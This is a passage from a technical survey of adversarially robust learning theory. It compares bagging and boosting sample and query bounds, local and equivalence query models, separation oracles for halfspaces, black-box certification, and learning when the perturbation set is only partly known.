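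After 100 draws, the learner has seen at most 100 points. If it must output a member of H, it has to accept 100 exceptions. Its best option is to place all of them around unseen points, but at least half of those belong to nature's 200. On average, then, at least 50 exceptions fall on nature's points, and the robust risk is at least 50/200, or 0.25. For any larger sample, the learner fails on a larger version of the construction, and Montasser and colleagues merge the versions of all sizes into one class of VC dimension 1.

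A majority vote of any three different predictors from the 300-point class is correct everywhere, because no two of them are wrong on the same input. An attacker can defeat a single predictor with any altered input it gets wrong, but can defeat a majority vote only with an altered input that at least half of the predictors get wrong.

The 2019 learner built such votes by boosting. Up to logarithmic factors, it needed d·d*/ε examples, which can be exponential in d, and it called RERM about m^d times. Montasser replaced boosting with bagging, a method from the 1990s that trains the same procedure on many random resamples of the data and takes a vote of the resulting predictors. For each resample, the learner chooses a random length t between a quarter of the sample and nearly all of it, draws t examples with replacement from the first t, and runs RERM on them. With about d* + log(1/δ) resamples,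 the vote has a robust risk of order (d + log(1/δ))/m. It therefore needs on the order of d/ε examples, without the factor d*. The calls to RERM can run in parallel, whereas boosting rounds must run one after another.

The number of calls still depends on the dual dimension d*, and Montasser proves that this is unavoidable for learners that access H only through RERM. For every d there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which such a learner, if it makes only d* − 1 calls, has robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. For d = 10, the learner therefore needs at least 2,047 calls.

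The case d = 1, where d* = 3, shows the idea. Suppose two calls have returned the predictors f1 and f2. The class is so large that neither is likely to be the perfectly robust one. For some pair of inputs, f1 outputs 0 on both, f2 outputs 1 on both, and every other predictor outputs 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The learner needs to know which input is which, but f1 and f2 don't distinguish them, so it can only guess, and the attacker exploits a wrong guess. In ordinary learning, by contrast, three calls to a non-robust minimizer followed by a majority vote are enough.

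### The counting proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the same number of examples independently, with a different form of bagging and a short proof. Their method, binomial bagging, runs RERM on every subset of the m training examples and takes the majority vote of the 2^m results. This is the same as keeping each example with probability 1/2 and averaging over all outcomes.

Assume that some hypothesis has no robust errors on the sample. Let q be the number of examples (x_i, y_i) for which the vote formed from the other m − 1 examples is wrong at some point in U(x_i). The proof shows that q is at most 60d, however large m is. For each of these q examples, fix a "witness" z_i, a point in U(x_i) where that vote is wrong.

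The first step shows that many subsets lead to many errors. Exactly half of all subsets omit example i, and these are the ones that form the vote without it. Since that vote is wrong at z_i, at least half of their predictors are wrong there. Each witness therefore fools at least a quarter of all 2^m predictors, so a predictor is wrong on at least q/4 witnesses on average. Let g be the fraction of predictors that are wrong on at least q/5 witnesses. These are wrong on at most q each, and the rest on fewer than q/5, so

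q/4 ≤ g·q + (1 − g)·q/5.

It follows that g is at least 1/16.

The second step shows that no single pattern of errors can occur too often. A pattern records which of the q witnesses a predictor gets wrong. Sauer's lemma, a standard result about the VC dimension, limits the number of patterns that H can produce on q points to (eq/d)^d when q is at least d, where e ≈ 2.718. (If q is smaller than d, there is nothing to prove.) At least 2^m/16 subsets produce patterns with q/5 or more errors, so some such pattern must come from at least

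2^m / (16·(eq/d)^d)

different subsets.

But a subset that contains example i cannot produce an error at z_i, because RERM's output is correct on every perturbation of the examples it was given. Every subset behind the pattern must therefore omit all of the examples whose witnesses it gets wrong. There are at least q/5 of these, which leaves at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets. Comparing the two counts gives

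2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially. At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16·163^d, so the inequality fails there and for every larger q. So q ≤ 60d.

To apply this to new data, we can draw m + 1 examples and treat one as new. Each is equally likely to be the new one, and at most 60d of them would cause an error in that role, so the expected robust risk is at most 60d/(m + 1). For d = 1 and 6,000 examples, that is about 1%. To get a high-probability guarantee, Hanneke and Shaeiri take the majority of votes formed from many initial segments of the sample.

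The proof does not depend on the number of perturbations. The only fact it uses about U is that keeping an example forces RERM to be correct at that example's witness. When U(x) contains only x, the problem is ordinary learning, which has matching lower bounds, so the number of examples is optimal up to a constant factor.

In the agnostic setting, a kept example no longer guarantees a correct label, and a simple majority vote is too crude. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the fraction of predictors that output 1 as a score and average it over initial segments of the sample. The final predictor outputs 1 when this average exceeds a cut-off chosen using held-out examples. The number of examples needed is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², again the same as in ordinary learning. If the best robust risk R* is small, the excess risk over R* is of order √(R*·d/m) + d/m, ignoring the dependence on δ. With d = 10,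 m = 10,000 and R* = 0.01, this is about 0.004, compared with 0.03 for the general rate √(d/m).

Averaging over 2^m subsets is impractical. In the realizable setting, about d* random subsets for each initial segment are enough, up to logarithmic terms. Montasser's version needs about d* calls in total, so it is the better choice when each call requires many attack queries.

### What bagging saves when U is unknown

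Bagging uses the perturbation set U only when it calls RERM, so a learner with a perfect attack oracle can replace RERM with CycleRobust. Montasser observes that this reduces the number of queries from exponential in d and d* to a polynomial in d and d* multiplied by lit.

A rough count goes as follows. The learner runs CycleRobust about d* times. Each run receives at most about d/ε examples and passes over them at most lit + 1 times. The total is about

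d* · (d/ε) · lit

queries. For d = d* = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 1,000·lit. The old bound, even without the logarithmic factors in its exponent, is 2^10,000·lit, and 2^10,000 has more than 3,000 digits.

This count is too low, because the theorem behind it assumes that RERM returns members of H, while CycleRobust may return votes. The proof uses a bound on the number of error patterns, and that bound now depends on v instead of d. The number of runs now depends on v* instead of d*. Learning therefore takes v/ε examples and about v*·(v/ε)·lit queries, which is d·d*/ε examples and d·(d*)²·lit/ε queries up to logarithmic factors. With all unknown constants set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the example above now gives about 110,000·lit queries. Both counts are still polynomial, as Montasser states, but the number of examples for unknown U again includes a factor of d*.

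The learner cannot always avoid this by requiring its output to be in H. Suppose H again consists of the predictors that output 1 on exactly one natural number. The training set contains only the input 0 with label 0, and the attacker can turn it into any number except an unknown k. The only robust member of H is the one that outputs 1 at k. If the oracle always returns the smallest mistake, each query tests only one candidate for k, so no fixed number of queries guarantees finding it. CycleRobust can finish after one query because the predictor "always 0", which is not in H, is robust.

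The table leaves out logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ.

| Setting | Method | Examples | Oracle cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| U known, realizable | Boosting (2019) | d·d*/ε | m^d RERM calls |
| U known, realizable | Bagging (2026) | d/ε | d* RERM calls |
| U known, agnostic | Bagging inside boosting (2026) | d/ε² | d* RERM calls |
| U unknown, realizable | CycleRobust | lit/ε | lit²/ε queries |
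| U unknown, realizable | RLUA with second boosting (2021) | d·(d*)²/ε | 2^(d²·(d*)²)·lit + m queries |
| U unknown, realizable | Bagging with CycleRobust (2026) | d·d*/ε | d·(d*)²·lit/ε queries |
| U unknown, agnostic | Weighted Majority, up to a factor of 2 (2021) | lit/ε² | m² queries |
| U unknown, agnostic | Reduction to the realizable setting (2021) | d·(d*)²/ε² | 2^m·lit queries |

Bagging can take more queries than running CycleRobust once. For d = d* = 10, ε = 0.1 and lit = 1,000, again with constants set to 1, a single run needs 10,000 examples and 10 million queries. Bagging needs about 3,300 examples but 110 million queries. Its query count grows linearly with lit, while a single run's grows quadratically, so bagging also needs fewer queries once lit exceeds about 11,000.

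### What remains open

In 2021, Montasser and colleagues asked for a query bound of lit times a polynomial in d and d*, which bagging now provides. They also raised the possibility of a bound of lit times a polynomial in d alone, which could be much smaller because d* can be exponential in d. Montasser's lower bound suggests that bagging and boosting will not achieve this second bound, since a learner that uses the attack oracle only to run RERM may need d* runs. The lower bound does not rule out learners that use the individual counterexamples in some other way.

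The lower bound on queries for general classes is still only of order log log lit. It is also unclear whether an unknown U requires more examples than a known one, or whether the extra factor of d* comes only from the votes that CycleRobust returns.

Progress has been slowest in the agnostic setting. The agnostic methods of 2026 need an RERM that works when no hypothesis is perfect, and CycleRobust does not provide one. Searching through all subsets provides one but takes about 2^m·lit queries. Bagging reduces the m in the exponent, but the number of queries is still exponential. The known lower bounds come from realizable examples and give no reason to think that so many queries are necessary.

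All these bounds also cover the worst possible U. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that far fewer examples may be enough for a particular H and a particular known U, but the exact number is still a conjecture. For unknown U, Montasser and colleagues ask for a measure of a perturbation set's complexity, so that learning against a simple attacker would take fewer queries than learning against a complicated one. In the mistake game with altered inputs, Ashkezari leaves open what a learner can achieve with only an oracle and no information about U.

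## Do other kinds of query work?

A learner with a perfect attack oracle can only ask whether a predictor gives the label y everywhere in U(x). Other query models let the learner ask for the true label of a nearby input, or for any nearby mistake. For some classes, a learner needs millions of queries under one model but a single query under another.

### Matching the truth instead of one label

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, study learners that can query the neighbourhood of their training examples. They assume a true labelling c of all inputs and an attacker who can move x anywhere in the ball of radius ρ around it. A predictor h fails at x if some z in this ball has h(z) ≠ c(z). Under the definition used so far, h fails if some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x), so the label of x applies to all of U(x). Gourdeau and colleagues call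 their notion "exact-in-the-ball" robustness and the usual one "constant-in-the-ball" robustness.

Suppose the true labelling c switches from 1 to 0 at the input 0, and the attacker can move the input −1 by up to 2, so it can land anywhere from −3 to 1. The usual definition requires the label 1 on this whole interval, so c fails. The exact definition requires the predictor h to match c on the interval, including the switch at 0. If the attacker can reach the whole input space, the usual definition favours a constant predictor, whereas the exact one accepts only c. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023), the choice between the definitions depends on the data. Photographs of boats and dogs are far enough apart for the usual definition. The exact definition suits handwritten digits better, because a small change can turn a 3 into an 8 and so change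 the correct label.

The two definitions also differ in what the learner doesn't know. Under the usual definition with an unknown U, the learner knows that every reachable input has the label y but not which inputs are reachable, whereas in the model of Gourdeau and colleagues it knows the ball but not the labels of the inputs inside it.

### Asking for the label of a nearby input

A local membership query returns the true label of any input within a distance λ of a training example. Gourdeau and colleagues test how useful these queries are for learning conjunctions, one of the simplest classes of functions on n-bit strings. A conjunction outputs 1 exactly when certain bits have certain values, for example when bit 1 is 1 and bit 4 is 0. The attacker may flip up to ρ bits.

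In one example, all 80-bit strings are equally likely, the attacker can flip 20 bits, and the true conjunction fixes 40. A random string meets all 40 conditions about once in a trillion draws, so the learner sees only the label 0. Yet more than half of all strings meet at least 20 of the conditions, and the attacker can change any of these into a string with the label 1. Always predicting 0 is therefore almost never wrong on clean data but fails more than half the time under attack. To do better, the learner has to find the conjunction. Even if it knows which 40 bits matter, there are 2^40 ways to set them, and a query that returns 0 rules out only one.

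The proof uses two separate blocks of 2ρ bits. For each block, a conjunction is drawn that fixes every bit in it, and one of the two conjunctions is then picked as the true one. There are 2^(4ρ) possible pairs. An input with the label 0 rules out one conjunction per block, and so at most 2·2^(2ρ) pairs. If every label is 0, at least a fraction 1 − 3/2^ρ of the pairs remains possible after 2^ρ examples and 2^(ρ−1) queries, and the learner can only guess which member of the pair is true. For ρ = 20, a million examples and half a million queries still leave an expected risk above a quarter.

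The radius λ plays no part in this argument, so the learner gains nothing from being able to query further away. The cost is exponential in ρ, as it is with random examples alone. Conjunctions are learnable from a reasonable amount of data only if ρ grows no faster than log n, and membership queries do not move this limit. The same lower bound applies to every class that contains the conjunctions, including halfspaces on bit strings. (A halfspace is a linear predictor, which outputs 1 on one side of a hyperplane.)

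### Asking for any nearby disagreement

In a local equivalence query, the learner submits a predictor h and a training example x. The oracle either confirms that h agrees with the target concept c everywhere within distance λ of x, or returns a point z in that ball where they differ. This oracle is the counterpart of a perfect attack oracle for exact-in-the-ball robustness.

With λ = ρ, conjunctions become easy to learn under any distribution. The learner starts with a hypothesis that contains all 2n possible conditions. This requires every bit to be both 0 and 1, so the hypothesis never outputs 1. The hypothesis always includes every true condition, so any counterexample z must have the true label 1, and the learner can delete every condition that z violates. Each counterexample removes at least one condition. Deletions never invalidate an example that the oracle has confirmed, because they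 only bring the hypothesis closer to the truth. The learner therefore needs at most m + 2n queries for m examples. For 80-bit strings, 909 examples are enough for a risk of 0.1 with 95% confidence, so about 1,070 queries suffice, whatever ρ is.

For other classes, Gourdeau and colleagues feed the counterexamples to an online learner, much as CycleRobust does, and need about m·lit queries.

This success disappears if the query radius is even slightly smaller than the attacker's. Suppose the attacker can flip three bits, the oracle checks only two, and every training example is the string of all zeros. The true labeling rule is one of two conjunctions, "the first three bits are 1" or "the first four bits are 1". Both output 0 on every string with at most two ones, so no query can distinguish them. But the attacker can reach the string of three ones followed by zeros, which the two conjunctions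 label differently, so every predictor fails with certainty in one of the two cases. Gourdeau and colleagues extend the argument to any class with two hypotheses that agree throughout some ball of radius λ but not everywhere. They move the ball until a disagreement lies just outside it, within the attacker's reach. A defender whose testing tool searches a smaller region than the real attacker has the same problem, and running more tests doesn't solve it.

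A query radius larger than the attacker's can also increase the number of queries the learner needs. Gourdeau considers n hypotheses, where the i-th outputs the i-th bit. The only training example is again the string of zeros, and the attacker can flip one bit. With a query radius of 1, the learner submits "always 0", and the oracle has to return the string whose only 1 is in position i, which reveals that the i-th hypothesis is correct. If the oracle may return any string, it can choose one with many ones. The learner then needs at least log2 n queries, or 10 for n = 1,024.

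### Why membership queries cannot replace equivalence queries

In ordinary learning, random examples can replace equivalence queries. The learner tests its hypothesis on fresh examples and soon finds an error if the hypothesis is often wrong. Gourdeau uses singletons, the predictors that output 1 on exactly one input, to show that this substitution fails in robust learning.

Suppose every training example is the same 100-bit string, labeled 0, and the attacker can flip up to five bits. About 79 million strings are within reach, and any of the others could be the only one labeled 1. A membership query tests one string, so the learner needs almost 40 million queries for an even chance of finding it. The learner needs only one equivalence query, in which it submits the hypothesis "always 0" and receives the string as a counterexample. An attacker needs only one misclassified input within reach,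 and random sampling or a modest number of label checks is unlikely to find it.

Both kinds of query work for some classes, such as parity functions, because their labels change so readily. A parity function outputs 1 if the number of ones among a hidden set of bits is odd. Flipping one bit changes the label exactly when that bit belongs to the set, so n membership queries, one for each of the n bits, reveal the whole function. Equivalence queries need at most n counterexamples, since each provides a linear equation that the earlier ones did not imply.

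Gourdeau also proves that if a Littlestone tree of depth k fits inside the attacker's ball around its root, then for some distribution every learner needs at least (k − 1)/2 equivalence queries on average. For general classes, this bound is far stronger than the bound of order log log lit for perfect attack oracles. The proof can place a whole tree around one training example because the true labels may vary within the ball. For halfspaces over the real numbers, such trees have unlimited depth, so the expected number of queries is infinite.

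### Limiting the attacker's precision

That infinite tree requires an attacker who can hit an arbitrarily narrow gap between the learner's boundary and the true one. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore define an attacker of precision τ, who can use an input z only if the ball of radius τ around z meets two conditions. The ball must lie inside the ball of radius ρ around x, and h and c must each give a single label throughout it, with h's label different from c's.

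With precision τ, the Littlestone dimension of thresholds on an interval of length B falls from infinity to about log2(B/τ) − 1. For example, it is 21 when B is 6 and τ is one millionth.

For halfspaces in higher dimensions, the Perceptron algorithm gives a bound. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the true boundary passes through the origin with unit normal vector a. The learner starts with the weight vector w = 0 and predicts the sign of the inner product ⟨w, z⟩ for each input z. After a mistake on an input z with label y, it replaces w with w + yz.

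Since the truth is constant within τ of z, the point z lies at least τ from the true boundary, so each mistake raises ⟨a, w⟩ by at least τ. The squared length of w rises by at most B², where B now limits the length of every input, because y⟨w, z⟩ was not positive when the mistake occurred. After M mistakes,

Mτ ≤ ⟨a, w⟩ ≤ |w| ≤ B√M,

and so M ≤ B²/τ². With B = 10 and τ = 0.1, the learner makes at most 10,000 mistakes in any number of dimensions. The total number of queries is at most of order m·B²/τ².

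This restriction makes halfspaces learnable by weakening the attacker. The final predictor may still be wrong in a thin region near the true boundary, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can target that region. The restriction can also make the problem trivial. Flipping any relevant bit changes the output of a parity function, so an attacker who can only act on inputs whose label stays the same under any single flip can never attack it.

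### Separation oracles for halfspaces

Under the usual definition of robustness, a learner can exploit finite precision in a different way. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) uses a separation oracle, which answers questions about U without reference to any predictor. The learner submits an original x and a candidate z. The oracle either states that z belongs to U(x) or returns a hyperplane through z with all of U(x) on one side.

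In one dimension, the learner finds out either that the queried point is reachable or which side of it the reachable points lie on. One query about the point 1 therefore distinguishes worlds A and B, since the attacker can move −3 to 1 in world A but not in world B. But if the reachable interval could end at any real number, the learner may face the same endless halving as with a perfect attack oracle.

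Although U(x) can have any shape, the method needs only its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. If a halfspace gives every point of U(x) the same label, it gives that label to the hull as well. The algorithm rests on the ellipsoid method, a standard way to find a point in a convex set:

1. Keep an ellipsoid that contains every weight vector that could still be robust on the training sample, and test the vector w at its centre.
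2. For each training example, search for a reachable z that w mislabels. The mislabelled points of the hull form a convex set, so a second ellipsoid search, using the separation oracle, either finds one or shows that none exists.
3. If the search finds such a z, discard the half of the ellipsoid whose vectors do at least as badly at z as w does. Enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid and repeat.
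4. If w passes on every example, output it.

In d dimensions, the outer search takes on the order of d²b rounds, where b is the number of bits needed to write down the inputs, perturbations and solutions. For d = 10 and b = 64, this is 6,400 rounds, up to a constant factor. The outer search uses only certificates and counterexamples, so a perfect attack oracle can replace the second step. Halfspaces are therefore learnable through such an oracle if b is finite, even though their Littlestone dimension over the real numbers is infinite.

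Montasser and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Anyone who can efficiently check whether a halfspace is robust on U(x) can efficiently build an approximate separation oracle for U. So for halfspaces, a good attack program is nearly equivalent to a geometric description of the perturbation set.

The 2020 halfspace paper called the dependence on b unavoidable, even without an attacker, unless someone found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The number of arithmetic steps in such an algorithm does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Such an algorithm would still not make halfspaces over the reals learnable through a perfect attack oracle, because the lower bound for that problem is on the number of queries and holds however much arithmetic the learner does.

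### Attackers who see only labels

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) considers queries made by the attacker instead of the learner. The attacker knows the perturbation set but not the predictor, and can only submit inputs and see their labels. A customer checking the robustness of a purchased classifier is in the same situation, and Ashtiani and colleagues call that task black-box certification.

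How hard it is to check a predictor's robustness at x by querying its labels depends on the shape of U(x). For halfspaces in the plane, if U(x) is an ℓ1 ball (a diamond), any line that separates part of it from x also separates at least one corner from x. The predictor's labels at x and the four corners are therefore enough to determine whether it is robust at x, and about 1/ε² examples are enough to estimate the robust risk to within ε. If U(x) is instead a disc, no finite number of queries is enough, because a line can cut off a sliver that contains none of the queried points.

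For the disc, 24 labels per example are enough if the certifier is allowed a small tolerance, so that it may report any number between the robust risks for radius 1 and radius 1.01, give or take ε. This works because a regular polygon with 23 corners fits between the two circles. Tolerance does not help with singletons in the plane, a class of VC dimension 1, because the one exceptional point can always be somewhere that was not queried.

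Ashtiani and colleagues then connect how hard it is to attack a predictor with how hard it is to learn a robust one. Suppose an attacker finds a mistake whenever a predictor in H makes one, submits only inputs from the perturbation sets, and needs at most a fixed number of queries per example. A learner can run this attacker, record every input it submits, and add these inputs to the training set with the labels of their originals. If a hypothesis in H labels the enlarged set correctly, the attacker finds no mistake. Since it never misses one, the hypothesis is robust on the whole sample. For diamonds, the learner adds the four corners of each example's diamond to the training set and runs an ordinary learner for halfspaces.

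If H also has a compression scheme that returns members of H, robust learning needs on the order of d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. Conversely, if robust learning for such a class needs many more examples than this, every attacker of this kind must make many queries.

The Littlestone dimension does not appear in this result, even though it determines what a perfect attack oracle can achieve. Thresholds on the real line show why. Suppose the attacker can move −3 to any point up to and including an unknown limit. A perfect attack oracle may return unhelpful mistakes forever. An attacker that sees only labels has to submit the limit itself, because otherwise it would miss some threshold just below the limit. A learner that sees the attacker's queries can therefore read off the limit. If the limit is not reachable, as in the impossibility proof of Lechner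 and colleagues, no attacker that sees only labels can succeed with finitely many queries.

The attacker's successful attacks give the learner much less information than its full list of queries. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) considers learners that can use H only through an ordinary, non-robust learning program. On some problems, a learner with such a program and a perfect attack oracle needs as many oracle calls as there are perturbations of an example. In the paper's construction, a large set of points is divided between two original examples in a way the learner doesn't know, and each counterexample reveals which original only one of the points belongs to.

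If the learner instead has the complete list of perturbations, it can boost the ordinary program with about (log m + log |U|)² calls to it, where |U| is the largest number of perturbations of any input. Montasser and colleagues also describe a sampling oracle, which draws random perturbations from U(x), using weights the learner chooses, and returns their total weight. With this oracle, the learner can use the same method without the list.

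### Which of these oracles could someone build?

People can answer membership queries, but only about inputs that make sense to them. Gourdeau and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment in which a learning program generated handwritten characters that often looked meaningless to the human labellers. Researchers responded to this problem by keeping queries close to real examples. But membership queries are also the kind that fails on conjunctions and singletons.

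A local equivalence oracle is harder to build because it requires both the true label of every input in the ball and a search for disagreements. Gourdeau proposes approximating it by simulating an adversary, which makes the approximation a form of adversarial training.

For halfspaces and norm balls, a perfect attack takes one line of code. If each coordinate can change by up to r, the worst change moves every coordinate by r in the direction that hurts most, and the predictor is robust exactly when

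y⟨w, x⟩ > r · (|w1| + … + |wd|).

This convenience is lost with only slightly more complex predictors. For predictors that take the sign of a quadratic polynomial, the halfspace paper cites a proof that robust learning against such changes is computationally intractable even if some hypothesis is perfect, and even though ordinary learning is efficient. Gourdeau also notes that deciding whether a predictor changes its label within U(x) can be intractable, even with a full description of U.

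Ashtiani and colleagues cite attacks from 2017 and 2018 that used only labels and succeeded against trained neural networks. But their theorem requires an attacker that never misses a mistake and never submits an input from outside the perturbation sets. They leave open whether attackers without these properties also lead to efficient robust learners.

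## How much does partial knowledge of the perturbations help?

A defender who cannot specify the perturbation set often still knows something about it. For example, an engineer may be sure that attackers make small changes to an image's pixels, without knowing how small. Lechner and colleagues represent such knowledge as a family of candidate sets. The learner knows the family but not which member is the true set, U*, and must reach a low robust risk under U*. If the candidates are balls of unknown radius and some hypothesis is perfectly robust, clean examples alone are enough to learn every class of finite VC dimension d. Other families still require an attack oracle, and for some even a perfect oracle is not enough.

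### Putting the candidates in order

Lechner and colleagues call a candidate U smaller than a candidate V with respect to H if, at every input x, every hypothesis in H that changes its label somewhere in U(x) also does so somewhere in V(x). ("Smaller" here includes equality.) Any hypothesis in H that is robust against V on an example is then also robust against U on that example. A family is totally ordered if, of any two candidates in it, one is smaller than the other.

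In the simplest case, U(x) lies inside V(x) for every x, which makes U smaller than V for any H. The balls of all possible radii in a given metric therefore form a totally ordered family. The radius may also vary between inputs, as long as, for any two candidates, one has the larger radius at every input. For example, the defender may know that dark images tolerate twice as much change as bright ones, but not the overall scale.

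The order can also hold without inclusion. Suppose H consists of thresholds on a line. One attacker can move x anywhere between x − 1 and x + 1, and another can only leave x in place or move it to one of the two end points. If a threshold labels any point in the interval differently from x, it also labels one of the end points differently from x. Each candidate is therefore smaller than the other with respect to thresholds, although the first contains infinitely many points and the second only three.

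Worlds A and B from the two-world example are not comparable, because perturbations can change the label that the threshold 0 assigns to −3 only in world A, and the label it assigns to 3 only in world B.

### Fitting the largest set the sample allows

A candidate perturbation set is consistent with a sample if some hypothesis in H makes no robust errors on the sample under that set. For a totally ordered family of candidates, Lechner and colleagues use maximally robust empirical risk minimization (MRERM), which finds the largest consistent candidate and returns a hypothesis that makes no robust errors on the sample under it.

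In the realizable setting, some hypothesis has zero robust risk under U*, so U* is an allowed candidate. The largest allowed candidate is therefore at least as large as U*, and the returned hypothesis also makes no robust errors on the sample under U*. MRERM thus gives the same guarantee as RERM with a known U*, without identifying U*.

Suppose the sample contains −3 with label 1 and 3 with label 0, and the attacker can move either point by less than an unknown distance r. The largest r at which some threshold still classifies both points correctly under any attack is 3, and only the threshold 0 does so at that distance. That threshold is still robust if the true r is only 1. If the sample also contains −1 with label 1 and 2 with label 0, the largest possible distance falls to 1.5 and the learner returns the threshold 0.5. More examples can lower the distance further, but never below the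 true r. Using the largest distance that fits the sample is therefore safer than training for a large radius chosen in advance, which may force errors on the data.

Sometimes there is no largest allowed candidate. If the attacker can move the two original points by up to and including r, the sample allows every r below 3 but not 3. The learner then uses the union of all the allowed sets, which contains every point less than 3 away. H may contain no hypothesis that fits this union. For example, if H contains only the thresholds below 0 and the sample contains only −3 with label 1, no hypothesis in H outputs 1 on every point between −6 and 0. Lechner and colleagues solve this by adding limits of hypotheses to H, here the predictor that outputs 1 on all negative numbers. On any finite set of inputs, each added predictor agrees with some original member of H, so the VC dimension does not change.

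If the radius is a k-bit number, the learner can use binary search to find the largest allowed candidate in about k calls to RERM. Each call may be hard to compute, and Lechner and colleagues leave open whether approximate versions of RERM would be good enough.

The rule comes from *Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations* (Lechner, Urner and Ben-David, 2023), which studies settings where the people being classified alter their own data. For example, applicants adjust their applications to meet a university's published admission criteria. If the university doesn't know how much effort a place is worth to applicants, the possible sets of adjustments form a totally ordered family, because a more valuable place makes more adjustments worthwhile.

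Applying MRERM once does not guarantee a low robust risk on new examples. If the family has only one member, U is known, and in that case RERM can fail and the learner may need a vote of several hypotheses. Lechner and colleagues therefore replaced RERM with MRERM in the 2019 boosting learner. That learner's guarantee depends on compression, which requires that a few training examples determine each hypothesis in the vote. MRERM qualifies because it uses only the examples and the known family.

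In the realizable setting, the resulting learner works for every class of finite VC dimension and every totally ordered family. It uses on the order of d·2^d·log(1/δ)/ε clean examples and no queries. This result covers thresholds on the real line, which no learner can learn when U is completely unknown, even with a perfect attack oracle.

### Removing the exponential factor

For d = 10, the factor d·2^d is 10,240. The 2^d comes from the dual VC dimension in the analysis of boosting, and the bagging learners of 2026 removed it for known U. Hanneke and Shaeiri's counting proof also extends to totally ordered families. The argument below adapts their proof but is not a theorem from their paper, and it sets aside measurability conditions.

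The learner runs MRERM on every subset of the m training examples and takes the majority vote of the results. The counting proof needs only two facts about the hypotheses in the vote:

1. They all come from a class of VC dimension d. This holds because adding limits to H does not change its VC dimension.
2. A hypothesis fitted to a subset that contains the example (x, y) outputs y at every point of U*(x).

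For the second fact, the full sample allows U*, so every subset of the sample does too. The largest candidate V that the subset allows is therefore at least as large as U*. The fitted hypothesis outputs y throughout V(x), so by the definition of the order, its label doesn't change within U*(x). It therefore outputs y on all of U*(x), which contains x.

If there is no largest allowed candidate, the fitted hypothesis is a limit of hypotheses fitted to larger and larger candidates. Eventually these candidates are at least as large as U*, so the hypotheses fitted to them label each point of U*(x) correctly, and so does their limit.

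The rest of the proof is unchanged. There are at most 60d training examples on which the vote formed from the other m − 1 examples fails under U*. The expected robust risk is therefore at most 60d/(m + 1), and the same averaging over initial segments of the sample gives a sample complexity of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε.

This number of examples is of the same order as when U is known and as in ordinary learning without an attacker. So in the realizable setting, not knowing the radius of a perturbation ball increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor.

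Different hypotheses in the vote may be fitted to different perturbation sets. In the four-point example, the subset {−3, 3} allows a distance of 3, but the full sample allows only 1.5. This doesn't affect the proof, which compares each hypothesis only with U*. U* appears only in the analysis, so the learner doesn't need to compute anything with it.

Running MRERM on all 2^m subsets is impractical, but Montasser's version of bagging also works here, because its main lemma uses only the class's VC dimension and the fact that each fitted hypothesis is robustly correct on its own sample. About d* + log(1/δ) runs of MRERM are enough. With d* = 10 and a 16-bit radius, this comes to a few hundred calls to RERM, up to a constant factor.

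### When no hypothesis is perfectly robust

In the agnostic setting, clean examples are not enough even for a totally ordered family with two members. Lechner and colleagues prove this with three inputs: left, middle and right. The left input occurs with label 1 a quarter of the time, and the right input occurs with label 0 three quarters of the time. Under the small candidate, the attacker can move the left input to the middle but cannot move the right one. Under the large candidate, the attacker can move both to the middle. The two hypotheses in H differ only in how they label the middle input.

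| Labels of left, middle, right | Robust risk under the small candidate | Robust risk under the large candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

If a learner labels the middle input 1, it does worse than the best hypothesis by at least 1/2 under the large candidate. If it labels the middle input 0, it does worse by at least 1/4 under the small one. The clean data look the same under both candidates, so no learner can choose the right label for both.

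MRERM gives the wrong answer here if the large candidate is the true one. Once the sample contains both inputs, the method rules out the large candidate because that candidate would require the middle input to have both labels. MRERM therefore selects the small candidate and labels the middle input 1, giving a robust risk of 3/4. In the realizable setting, the learner can rule out any candidate that conflicts with the sample, but when no hypothesis is perfectly robust, a conflict may only mean that some errors are unavoidable.

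A perfect attack oracle solves this problem. Given m training examples, the method is:

1. Run MRERM on every subset of the examples that allows at least one candidate, and record the hypothesis and the largest allowed candidate.
2. Sort the subsets by these candidates, from smallest to largest.
3. Test a subset by asking the oracle whether its hypothesis is robust on every example in the subset.
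4. Use binary search to find the first subset in the list that passes the test.
5. From that subset and all those after it, choose the one with the most examples, and run the realizable learner on it.

A subset passes the test exactly when its recorded candidate is at least as large as U*. If the candidate is that large, the hypothesis is robust under U*. Conversely, if the oracle certifies the hypothesis on every example, then U* is one of the subset's allowed candidates, so the recorded candidate, which is the largest of these, is at least as large as U*. The subsets that pass are therefore all at the end of the list, and binary search can find where they begin. The chosen subset is the largest on which some hypothesis is robust under U*.

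The list has at most 2^m entries, so the search takes about m tests of at most m queries each, or about m² queries in total. For 100 examples, this is about 10,000 queries, compared with about 10^30 × lit for the agnostic method that makes no assumptions about U. Computation is still exponential in m, because the learner has to fit up to 2^m subsets.

The published result uses on the order of d·2^d·log(1/δ)/ε² examples. Montasser's agnostic method boosts a bagging learner on the largest realizable subset. It should reduce the number of examples to about d/ε² for ordered families as well, up to logarithmic factors.

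The Littlestone dimension does not appear in these bounds. The lower bound for a completely unknown U used a sequence of perturbation sets in which each successive set lets the attacker reach more points from one original point and fewer from the other. No two of those sets are comparable, so a totally ordered family can contain at most one of them. The learner only has to compare U* with the finitely many candidates in its list, so it does not have to determine U* exactly, even if the radius is a real number of unlimited precision.

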